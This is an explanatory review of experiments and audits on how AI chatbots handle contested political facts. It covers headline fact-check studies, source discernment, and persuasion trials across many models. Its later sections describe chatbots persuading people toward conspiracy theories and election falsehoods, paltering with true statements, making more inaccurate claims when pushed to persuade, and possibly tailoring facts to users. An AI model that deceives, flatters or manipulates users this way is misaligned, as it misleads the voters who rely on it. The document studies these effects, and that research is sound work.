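Researchers do not yet know how often chatbots go further and change the facts. The political scientist Adam Berinsky and his colleagues at MIT are studying this, but in Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, they said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. States United tried to find out by putting its questions to Google through an account with a history of reading claims that recent elections were crooked. Partway through, Google replaced its written summaries with lists of links, which undermined the test. The lists were much the same for this account as for an anonymous user, but one would not expect flattery to appear in links. Language is so far the only user trait for which auditors have solid evidence of a difference in accuracy.

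If chatbots do tailor facts to the user, users can't all base their trust on a single error rate. The same chatbot could be right 90% of the time for one user and 70% for another, and each would be most likely to get the errors they were least inclined to question.

### Right answers lost to a bad source

Search improves answers on average, but it also exposes models to incorrect pages. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) isolated how models respond to what they read. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The site's figure was sometimes correct and sometimes a half, a third, double or triple the true number. Ideally, a model should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one, and more when the new figure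 is closer to the truth than its own. If its first answer was right, it should keep that answer, which they call "correct defense".

Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models' answers shifted about as much when the site's figure moved them away from the truth as when it moved them closer. The site's popularity affected the models about twice as much as its reliability, but neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were better at distinguishing good figures from bad ones, but no better at distinguishing good sources from bad ones. Telling a model to rate the source before answering helped somewhat.

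Few of the questions were about contested political facts, since they came from trivia sets, World Bank statistics and public opinion surveys, and the models received a one-line report instead of a page they had found themselves. The weakness may be smaller for claims where a model's training data included hundreds of fact-checks. Still, it could do harm in politics, where people build websites so that searches will find them. A model could correctly answer a question about immigration and employment from the research in its training data, then give a worse answer after its search returned a campaign's press release. The user would see a new link but have no way of knowing that the model's answer had changed.

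### What audits cannot show

De la Fuente and colleagues describe their results on false claims as a best case because they asked about well-known controversies in single questions, whereas a determined user might get a model to accept a false claim by arguing at length. They also asked each question only once, though a model can answer the same question differently on another try. They reached five of the six models through programming interfaces, which can lack safeguards that the companies add to their public apps. Claude's app, for example, responds to election questions with a banner that links to a nonpartisan voter service. In records of what people ask Grok on X, users rather than auditors choose the claims, but researchers who score these records still depend on fact-checkers to determine which claims are true.

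Dependence on fact-checkers' verdicts limits every figure on contested claims. PolitiFact's staff choose what to check, favour claims that sound doubtful, and draw the line between "mostly false" and "half true" by judgement. A model that disagrees with them is usually wrong, but not always. On open questions, such as those about low-skilled wages, an auditor would have to grade whether the model conveyed the right amount of doubt. ISD's analysts noticed that even on voting procedure, models often gave unqualified answers to questions whose answer depended on the voter's circumstances.

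Audits also go out of date within months. DeVerna and colleagues tested GPT-4o, ISD was testing GPT-5.5 by June 2026, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5. The error rate States United found fell from about 7% or 8% in autumn 2025 to zero in early 2026, although the questions and states also changed. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring instead of occasional audits, but this would help users only if someone showed them the current figures.

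None of these auditors measured what readers believed after seeing an answer. Two chatbots that are each wrong 14% of the time could affect those beliefs very differently if readers notice one's errors but can't distinguish the other's from its correct answers.

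## Experiments in which an AI rules on political headlines

Two experiments showed people real AI models' unedited verdicts on political headlines, including the wrong ones. In the older experiment, the verdicts did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. In the newer one, they helped considerably, and much of the difference comes from the newer model being right far more often. In both experiments, people's judgments also shifted towards the AI's verdict when it was wrong.

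### An early ChatGPT and forty headlines

The older experiment is best read as history because it tested a model that nobody can use any more. In January 2023, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each of 40 real headlines was likely to be true (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). Twenty were true and twenty false, and half favoured each party. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5 and could not search the web. It called 18 of the false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about 13. A typical unsure reply said the event was possible but gave no information on whether it had happened.

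The researchers then recruited Americans who matched the population on age, gender, race, education and party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each set, one group saw only the headlines, one saw ChatGPT's reply under every headline, and one could click a button to reveal the reply. A year later, at reviewers' request, the researchers added a fourth group to each set, which saw fact-checks written by people. The final sample was 2,159 people, with 241 to 311 in each group.

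Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw ChatGPT's replies than among those who saw only the headlines, a difference that chance could explain (the 95% confidence interval runs from −10.0 to +0.9). Among those who had the button, it was 0.3 points lower.

These averages include two clear effects. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Weighted by the number of headlines, these effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. Correct verdicts had no clear effect on belief, although people became 11 points more willing to share the three true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed.

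Participants seemed to ignore ChatGPT when it was right, even though they followed it when it misled them, probably because most people who could be persuaded to reject the false headlines already disbelieved them. The results from the group shown human fact-checks suggest this explanation. Discernment in that group was 18 points higher than with headlines alone, but nearly all of the gain came from greater belief in true headlines. Belief in the false ones hardly changed, even though every fact-check correctly labeled them false.

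The comparison between human fact-checks and ChatGPT was also unfair, because the researchers made sure the human fact-checks were right about all 40 headlines. Each fact-check first stated plainly whether the claim was true or false, then commented on the publisher's reputation. The 18 points therefore show how much people gain from correct, unambiguous verdicts, but are little evidence of whether people prefer human fact-checkers to AI ones. The comparison also spans a year and two rounds of recruitment. In every group with a recorded figure, at least half the recruits failed an attention check and were excluded from the analysis, so the results describe an unusually careful minority.

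People who had the button opened about 22 of the 40 replies on average, but roughly half of them opened nearly all the replies and the rest opened only a handful. When people had opened a reply that correctly called a headline false, they were 29 points *more* likely to believe the headline than people who had left the reply closed. Because people chose which replies to open, this difference does not show that the replies backfired. People may have looked up claims they already believed and kept believing them. Or people who click on everything may also tend to say yes to everything, which would fit the sharing results, where those who opened a reply were 29 to 39 points more willing to share the headline whatever ChatGPT had said about it. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and it shows that offering the button made no difference to discernment.

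### Live chatbots that lean left or right

The newer experiment, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), had 705 American adults rate how much they trusted eight recent political headlines, from 1 ("completely distrust") to 5 ("completely trust"). Participants then asked a chatbot at least one question about each headline and rated the headline again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the web during the conversation. It opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and was instructed to cite at least three sources, including a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

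The bot had two versions. The left bot drew its news from left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the right bot had right-leaning outlets and principles. Participants learned each bot's lean indirectly, from a list of example outlets (The Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot, Fox News and Breitbart for the right) and from blue or red tags on the citations. In study 1, 412 people used both bots, for four headlines each. In study 2, 293 people picked one bot and used it for all eight headlines.

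Both bots labelled most headlines correctly but made enough errors to show how people responded to them. The left bot correctly labelled 90% to 91% of false headlines and 88% to 91% of true ones. For the right bot, the figures were 85% to 91% and 80% to 86%.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
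| true | false (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| true | unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| false | false (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| false | true (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| false | unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the AI correctly called it true. Participants could argue with the AI or open its sources before rating again, but their ratings still moved an average of about one step in the wrong direction on a five-step scale.

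The "unverifiable" verdicts are harder to interpret. In study 1 they lowered trust indiscriminately, by similar amounts for true and false headlines. In study 2 they lowered trust in false headlines and slightly raised it in true ones, though not all of these shifts were statistically significant. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since a search can usually find reports of a real political event. But ChatGPT's unsure replies in 2023 had increased belief in false headlines. The difference may come from wording, since the one-word label "unverifiable" suggests that the headline failed a check, while a paragraph that begins by saying a claim is possible sounds like mild support.

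The bots' politics had a limited effect. He and colleagues asked people to place themselves and each bot on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and measured the distance between the two. For false headlines, distance made no difference, so a bot from the other side could debunk a falsehood as effectively as one from the user's own. For true headlines in study 1, distance mattered only when a distant bot confirmed a headline that was also distant from the user's politics, such as when the left bot told a conservative that a headline flattering to Democrats was true. Trust still rose, but by less than when the bot seemed politically closer to the middle.

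That is a sensible reaction to a source suspected of bias. By the same logic, a left bot that confirms a headline *welcome* to conservatives should be especially convincing to them. The regression estimates weakly support this, implying that distance from the bot slightly helps when the headline is close to the user's own politics, makes no difference at about two points away, and hurts beyond that. But when He and colleagues compared the groups directly, they confirmed only the difference for distant headlines.

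When people could choose, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates took the left bot, and 64% of conservatives took the right one. The other conservatives, more than a third, picked a fact-checker that advertised The Guardian and MSNBC. Choosing the right bot was a slight disadvantage, because it mislabelled more of the true headlines. Even when the bots were correct, conservatives in study 2 finished with somewhat less trust in true headlines than liberals, including those from mainstream outlets, which the two groups had trusted equally at the start.

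### What the errors cost at different accuracy rates

A bot's net benefit can be estimated from these shifts, here using the study 1 figures and leaving out "unverifiable" rulings. If the bot is right about 90% of headlines, trust in true headlines changes by an average of 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96, or +0.74, and trust in false ones by −0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.45, or −0.66. The table gives the same calculations for a bot that is right 60% of the time.

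| Bot's accuracy | True headlines | False headlines | Gain in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.74 | −0.66 | 1.40 |
| 60% | +0.17 | −0.29 | 0.46 |

Cutting the bot's accuracy by a third removes two-thirds of the benefit, because each lost right answer becomes a wrong answer that shifts trust in the wrong direction. The loss is greatest for true headlines, where the bot stops raising average trust once its accuracy drops to about 51%. It still widens the gap in trust between true and false headlines until its accuracy falls to about 45%. Even at 60% accuracy, where the average effect is positive, four in ten answers leave users further from the truth than before they asked.

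A figure of 60% is not far-fetched. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, compared ratings by Grok's public account on X with those of human fact-checkers for a sample of 100 posts and found agreement in 54.5% of cases. (The fact-checkers agreed with one another in only 64%, so some of those mismatches are reasonable disagreements and not errors.)

The calculation assumes that the bot is equally accurate on true and false headlines, that a step on the trust scale is worth the same wherever it occurs, and that the bot caused the whole change in trust. It also assumes that a 60% accurate bot's errors would fall on the same sort of headline as the errors in the experiment, but a worse bot would presumably also get obvious things wrong, and people might notice those errors. The most doubtful assumption is that users would respond to a 60% accurate bot as they did to one that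 was right nearly nine times in ten. They would surely trust it less if they kept noticing its errors, though they have no way to notice them if they never learn the right answers.

### Why the two experiments differ

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbots helped when the 2023 ChatGPT had not. The older model had no web search and was not set up for fact-checking, the headlines it checked varied widely in age, and participants saw screenshots of its replies instead of talking with it.

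A rough calculation shows how much the poorer verdicts matter. Suppose the people in study 1 had received the verdicts that ChatGPT gave in 2023, and had treated each unsure reply as "unverifiable". Trust in true headlines would have fallen by 0.46 and trust in false ones by 0.75, so the gap would have widened by only 0.29, against 1.40 with a bot that is right 90% of the time. With the shifts from study 2, the gap would have widened by 0.91, against 1.62. By this estimate, bad verdicts alone would have removed roughly two-fifths to four-fifths of the benefit. The range is wide because ChatGPT was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines, and the two studies found different effects of "unverifiable" verdicts on trust in true headlines.

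Live search probably helped mainly by making the verdicts more accurate. It also supplied links and recent evidence, which may have made the correct verdicts more convincing. Conversation may also have helped, since people could raise their doubts and get a reply. Neither study can separate these influences, because He and colleagues gave search and conversation to everyone and DeVerna and colleagues gave them to no one.

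People ignored ChatGPT on the 18 headlines it correctly called false in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, whereas a correct "false" lowered trust by about 0.8 points in the newer experiment. Accuracy cannot explain the difference, since the AI was right in both cases, but the response scale may partly explain it. DeVerna and colleagues offered only "yes" or "no", so a person who moved from mild doubt to flat disbelief would have answered "no" both times. A five-point scale would record that change.

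A more serious difference is that DeVerna and colleagues compared people who saw the AI's replies with people who did not, while the study by He and colleagues compared each person's second rating with their first. It had no group that rated the headlines twice without help, so some of the change could have come from a second look at the headline or a few minutes' thought.

A second look cannot explain the main pattern, though. It would move trust in true headlines in the same direction whatever the bot said, but trust rose by 0.93 points after "true" and fell by 0.96 after "false". Any change common to both cancels out in the 1.89-point gap between them. For false headlines the gap is 1.23 points. Other influences do depend on the verdict and could inflate both gaps. Participants may have given the second rating they thought the researchers wanted, and the headlines the bots got wrong may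 have been unusual in ways that made people easier to sway.

Experiments with a comparison group suggest that the effect is real, whatever its exact size. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received a chatbot's personalised replies about true and false statements improved in accuracy more than a control group did. But personalised replies are a different treatment from a verdict on a headline. In a more relevant preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved belief accuracy about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

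### How party and prior belief affect the response

Partisans on both sides seem willing to accept an AI's verdict, at least when its name has no political associations. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. Others saw labels from Ground News, a company that classifies the political bias of news coverage, and a third group saw the Ground News labels reversed. The ratings of liberals, moderates and conservatives all followed ChatGPT's labels, though liberals reacted more strongly to "inaccurate". The Ground News labels worked well only when they suited the reader's politics.

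The title slightly overstates the result, since Ground News raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT did. Comparing headlines that ChatGPT called accurate with those it called inaccurate is also a problem, because readers would probably have rated the first set higher without any labels. The analysis does not separate correct labels from incorrect ones, so it shows that people relied on ChatGPT but not whether they were right to.

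Two experiments compared AI with human sources of the same warning. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) put warnings on false news and attributed them to an AI, a platform, a crowd of users or fact-checkers. The AI's warnings were slightly more effective overall. Trust in news organisations affected how well people responded to the other three sources but not to the AI. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed with posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. AI labels reliably reduced reactions, reposts and comments on the false posts, while labels from independent fact-checkers did not. The effects were small, and fact-checking labels as a whole lowered engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 points from a base of 57.5%. Lower engagement also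 doesn't necessarily mean less belief, since people can decline to repost a claim they still believe.

The AI in these studies was a generic "AI" or a widely known product without a strong party label. Grok, by contrast, belongs to Elon Musk and has a public reputation as the anti-woke chatbot. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to a fact-check when Renault and colleagues told them it came from Grok, but not when they were told it came from Perplexity. The bots in the study by He and colleagues had a political lean but no brand, and participants learned of the lean from a list of outlets they read once in a tutorial. That is a much weaker signal than years of headlines about a chatbot's owner, which may be why the lean had so little effect.

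People's existing views on the subject also matter. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026), 1,372 people across two studies read a false claim that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. They then read a correction from an automated fact-checker. In the second study, some learned that the system was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate. With the 67% system, people who favoured gun control were more inclined to keep believing the claim, which suited their side. With the 97% system, prior views made less difference.

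Amaddio and colleagues describe this as bias, and some of it may be, but a rational reader would show the same pattern. If a checker is right 67% of the time on true and false claims alike, a "false" verdict should roughly halve the odds that a claim is true. A reader who initially thought the claim 80% likely to be true should end at about 66%, and one who started at 20% should end at 11%, which leaves them 55 points apart. A "false" verdict from the 97% checker should divide the odds by about 32, taking the first reader to 11% and the second to under 1%. To show bias, a study would have to find that people still believe the claim more than the checker's stated accuracy warrants. The more practical finding is that people do attend to an accuracy figure when they get one, so it is important that the figure be correct for the kind of claim they are judging.

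### Telling right verdicts from wrong ones

Horne, Hegemann and Amaddio mainly show how people respond to a verdict when it is right. Discernment also depends on how people respond when it is wrong, and the best evidence on that comes from comparing how people in the two main experiments responded to the same verdict on true and on false headlines. Someone who could spot the AI's errors would respond strongly to a right verdict and weakly to a wrong one.

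In the newer experiment, the verdict "true" raised trust in a headline by 0.93 and 1.09 points when it was right, but by only 0.45 and 0.27 when it was wrong. A lack of room on the scale can't explain the smaller rise, because false headlines started with less trust and had further to rise. But people may not have noticed anything wrong with the AI's answers. A reader who accepted every answer uncritically, but sensibly doubted the false headlines from the start, would produce the same pattern. If an AI's "true" multiplies the odds by six, a claim that starts at 5% should rise by 19 percentage points, and one that starts at 40% should rise by 40.

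People showed no such ability when the verdict was "false". Trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points for true headlines, and by 0.78 and 0.85 for false ones. In the 2023 experiment, belief also dropped clearly when ChatGPT wrongly called a headline false, but not when it was right. True headlines started with more trust, so these results don't show that people were worse than chance at judging the verdicts. But nothing in the reply, the sources or the conversation led people to keep trusting a true headline when the AI called it false. People already tend to err most by doubting true news, and a mistaken "false" verdict reinforces this.

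Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found the same deference to misplaced warnings on news headlines in three experiments with 1,313 people. They argue that deferring is a reasonable habit because the labels people usually see come from human fact-checkers and are mostly correct. But a person who learned to trust labels from Snopes may also trust those from a chatbot that is wrong far more often.

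How readily people defer to AI varies by setting. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people decided with and without AI advice. Most concerned medical images, online reviews or other non-political material, and one concerned the truth of news headlines. When the AI disagreed with someone's first judgement, the person switched in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% where it was wrong. The main problem in these datasets was that people stuck to their own answers too often, whereas people in the newer headline experiment switched readily towards both right and wrong answers. In both settings, people had limited ability to tell good advice from bad. The 14-point gap in the pooled data means that they had some signal about which advice to take, though it may have come from how sure they were of their first answer.

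No published experiment has yet settled how much of that signal comes from the AI's answer itself. A researcher would have to randomly give people either a correct or an incorrect verdict on the same headline, each with the kind of argument and sources a chatbot would supply, and see whether the incorrect verdict influenced people less. In both main experiments, the model's own errors determined which headlines got incorrect verdicts, so neither ran this test.

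## Experiments in which people discuss a political question with a chatbot

Unlike a one-sentence verdict on a headline, a conversation lets users object or ask for proof, and the chatbot can answer each time with a new argument. In experiments, this has only partly favoured the truth. People who look into a political topic with an ordinary chatbot come away better informed, but a chatbot instructed to argue for a falsehood can persuade people about as well as one that argues for the truth.

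### Looking things up with a chatbot

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in Britain to research political topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Each person researched two of four topics (immigration, climate change, criminal justice and Covid policy), and the other two served as a comparison. Before and after the research, participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with eight true and eight false statements.

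Researching a topic led people to believe true statements about it more and false ones less. This gain in discernment was 0.26 in the units of the statistical model, and it was only 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with a search engine. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

The comparison with search is less exact than the title suggests. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to +0.13, so chatbots could plausibly have produced anywhere from a third less learning than search to a half more. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance that differences within 0.05 of zero were too small to matter. The interval extends beyond that range, so the study did not establish that the two tools were equivalent.

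In a second trial, 1,711 people researched the topics with GPT-4o. The researchers left the model unchanged for some people, and for others instructed it to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. These instructions made no detectable difference to what people learned (estimate 0.03, interval −0.06 to +0.12).

That is surprising, because a chatbot that pushes half its users towards the truth and half away from it should leave them no better informed on average. The interval is too narrow to include a loss that large. Perhaps the model argued for an opinion on the issue but still answered factual questions correctly. Participants also had a research task and could steer the conversation back to it.

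People who researched a topic came to agree more with progressive views on it and less with conservative ones. Search engine users shifted about as much as chatbot users, so a slant specific to chatbots probably doesn't explain the change.

### The same theory argued both ways

In the first prominent experiment on changing false beliefs through conversation, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a GPT-4 model argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024). Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. But because the chatbot only argued against the theories, the results don't show whether the people it persuaded were discerning or would have believed false claims from it too. Most research on human fact-checks has the same limitation.

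In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Across three studies, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a version of GPT-4o that argued either for or against the theory. Some theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, no longer divide the parties much. Others, about Covid or rigged American elections, concern contested political facts.

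The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard model. In the third, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued for. Another AI system then rated the accuracy of the claims from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after the case for the theory | Belief after the case against | Accuracy of claims for | Accuracy of claims against |
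|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two studies, participants' beliefs moved toward whichever side the chatbot took, by statistically indistinguishable amounts. For someone who starts at 50%, a rise of 13.7 points is the correct response to evidence that is about 1.8 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, and a fall of 12.1 points is correct if the evidence is about 1.6 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. The full evidence about a single theory cannot favour both sides, so at least one group was responding to a selection of the evidence, to errors in it, or to the way the chatbot presented it.

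OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the standard model from arguing for conspiracy theories as readily as the altered one. In the first study, arguing for a theory about election manipulation raised belief in it by 13.6 points, while arguing against it lowered belief by 5.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Only 56 people chose such a theory, so this is weak evidence that election falsehoods are harder to correct than to spread.

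The truth had one advantage that doesn't show up in the averages. In the first study, belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of those who heard the case against their theory, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory tended to convince many people that it might be partly true, while arguments against it persuaded fewer people but led more of them to give it up almost entirely.

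People also liked the misleading chatbot better. Their agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after it argued against one. They rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative, and rated both versions about equally unbiased. A developer choosing between them by user ratings would pick the misleading one.

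The damage could be reversed, at least in the short term. The researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 17.7 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. Part of that fall may have come from the announcement itself, since people have good reason to discard what a source told them when they learn it deceived them. Users rarely get such an announcement outside an experiment.

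### What an instruction to be accurate changed

In the third study, truth did have an advantage. Instructing the chatbot to be accurate cut the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.8, while the effect of arguing against the theories stayed about the same.

The model did not really argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and this accounts for a little under half of the improvement. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, where the model often began by advocating the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. In the other 85%, the averages imply that belief still rose by about 8 points, two-thirds of the rise without the instruction.

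The model did this with claims that were nearly all accurate. Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. For example, a chatbot can truthfully describe past cases of government secrecy and let the user conclude that the present case is also one. Checking each sentence would not expose this, because no sentence is false.

### Persuasion and accuracy across 19 models

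*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on deliberate persuasion. Each of 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them to take one side of a political issue. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, so the results show changes in opinion, not in factual belief. The models also made factual claims to support their case, and an AI system with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 of them. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

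The chatbots' claims were rated accurate 81% of the time, but accuracy fell when the researchers pushed for more persuasion. Of the eight strategies they gave the models, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. When told to supply facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other strategies, and the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

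| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| training on transcripts of persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| telling the model to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

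Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Opinion would shift by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The chatbot would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. A user would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, mixed in with about three times as many accurate claims as in the average condition.

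The tradeoff between persuasion and accuracy is not a law, however. Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The false claims don't seem to have done the persuading either, since telling a model to make things up brought no extra effect. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A model that has used its best evidence in the first five claims presumably has to reach for something worse by the twentieth. (The test with made-up information was a weak one, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.)

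In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate in the 2024 American presidential election or in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 2,300 people took part in the American experiment, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) published alongside the paper. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims.

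The chatbots on the right were not clearly less persuasive than those for the opposing candidates, though they should have been if voters could sense inaccuracy. The effects on voting intentions were measured by comparing people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the opponent's. In Canada, the chatbot for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre raised his support by 9.8 points, and the one for the Liberal Mark Carney raised his by 8.4. The chatbots on the right did somewhat worse in the United States (2.2 points for Donald Trump, 3.1 for Kamala Harris) and in Poland (6.3 for Karol Nawrocki, 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski), but the margins of error overlap.

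### Accurate history that shifts opinions

All of these chatbots were used to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI can change opinions when its text is accurate and nobody has asked it to take a side. They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The accounts came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote either in its default manner or with a liberal or conservative framing. Participants had no conversation with the AI. After reading, they gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

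Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of GPT-4o's default account averaged 3.57. The average was 3.67 with the liberal framing and 3.36 with the conservative framing. The liberal framing moved readers of every political leaning, while the conservative framing reliably moved only conservatives.

The default account matters most for ordinary users, and its effect was a tenth of a point. Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline. The study had no group that read nothing, so it shows that GPT-4o left readers more liberal than Wikipedia did, but not which of the two was slanted. The events were also deliberately obscure. Karell told Dolan (2026), for the PsyPost article *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he would probably have found no effect for an event as familiar as the January 6 riot. Most contested political facts are closer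 in familiarity to the riot than to the Seattle strike.

Still, the facts in these accounts were all true, so accepting them was not overreliance. Better calibrated trust in an AI's factual claims would not protect anyone from this kind of influence.

### A chatbot against an article with the same content

A chatbot may be no better than a page of text at arguing against a falsehood. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, with 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 election. Prebunking means rebutting a false claim before people meet it. Some voters learned from GPT-4o why a set of rumours was false, such as claims that noncitizens had swung results in Arizona and Nevada or that dead people filled the voter rolls. Others got material on an unrelated voting topic. Everyone then read real articles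 that spread the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

The rebuttals lowered belief by 0.32 points, and by similar amounts among Democrats, independents and Republicans. When the researchers questioned 4,385 of the voters again the week after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points. These effects are much smaller than those on conspiracy theories, but the voters had not picked rumours they were unsure about, and they read articles promoting the rumours just before giving their answers.

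About nine in ten voters received the material through a chatbot that followed a script, and the rest read it as an article. The article did at least as well. In a simple analysis, it lowered belief by 0.66 points, compared with 0.29 for the chatbot, a difference just short of statistical significance. Linegar and colleagues rightly avoid calling the article better, since only 624 people were in the article group. Part of the gap may come from people who hardly used the chatbot, since 31% of those assigned to it sent fewer than three messages.

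The rebuttals also lowered belief in rumours they had not mentioned, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance to misinformation, and it may be. But every rumour in the experiment was false, so the result would be the same if people had become more dismissive of any report of election problems. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would also need to include true reports, such as a real case of a county mishandling ballots.

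Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether a conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 52% more for GPT-4.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, a single message was enough to move people towards the truth about immigration, inflation and other topics, by 0.35 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.10 in the control group. A factual rumour may need only one good rebuttal, which an article can supply, whereas an opinion can rest on many considerations, and a chatbot can address the ones the user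 says matter.

### Evidence, fluency or sheer volume

People could be moving because a chatbot gives them good evidence, because it writes smoothly, or because it makes so many claims that some of them stick. Smooth writing alone can't explain the results. The models wrote fluently whatever their instructions, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that moral appeals persuaded less than facts did. In Canada, the chatbot for Poilievre raised intentions to vote for him by 7.2 points when it could cite facts and by 2.5 when Lin and colleagues told it not to. (Taking facts away made no reliable difference to voting intentions for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.)

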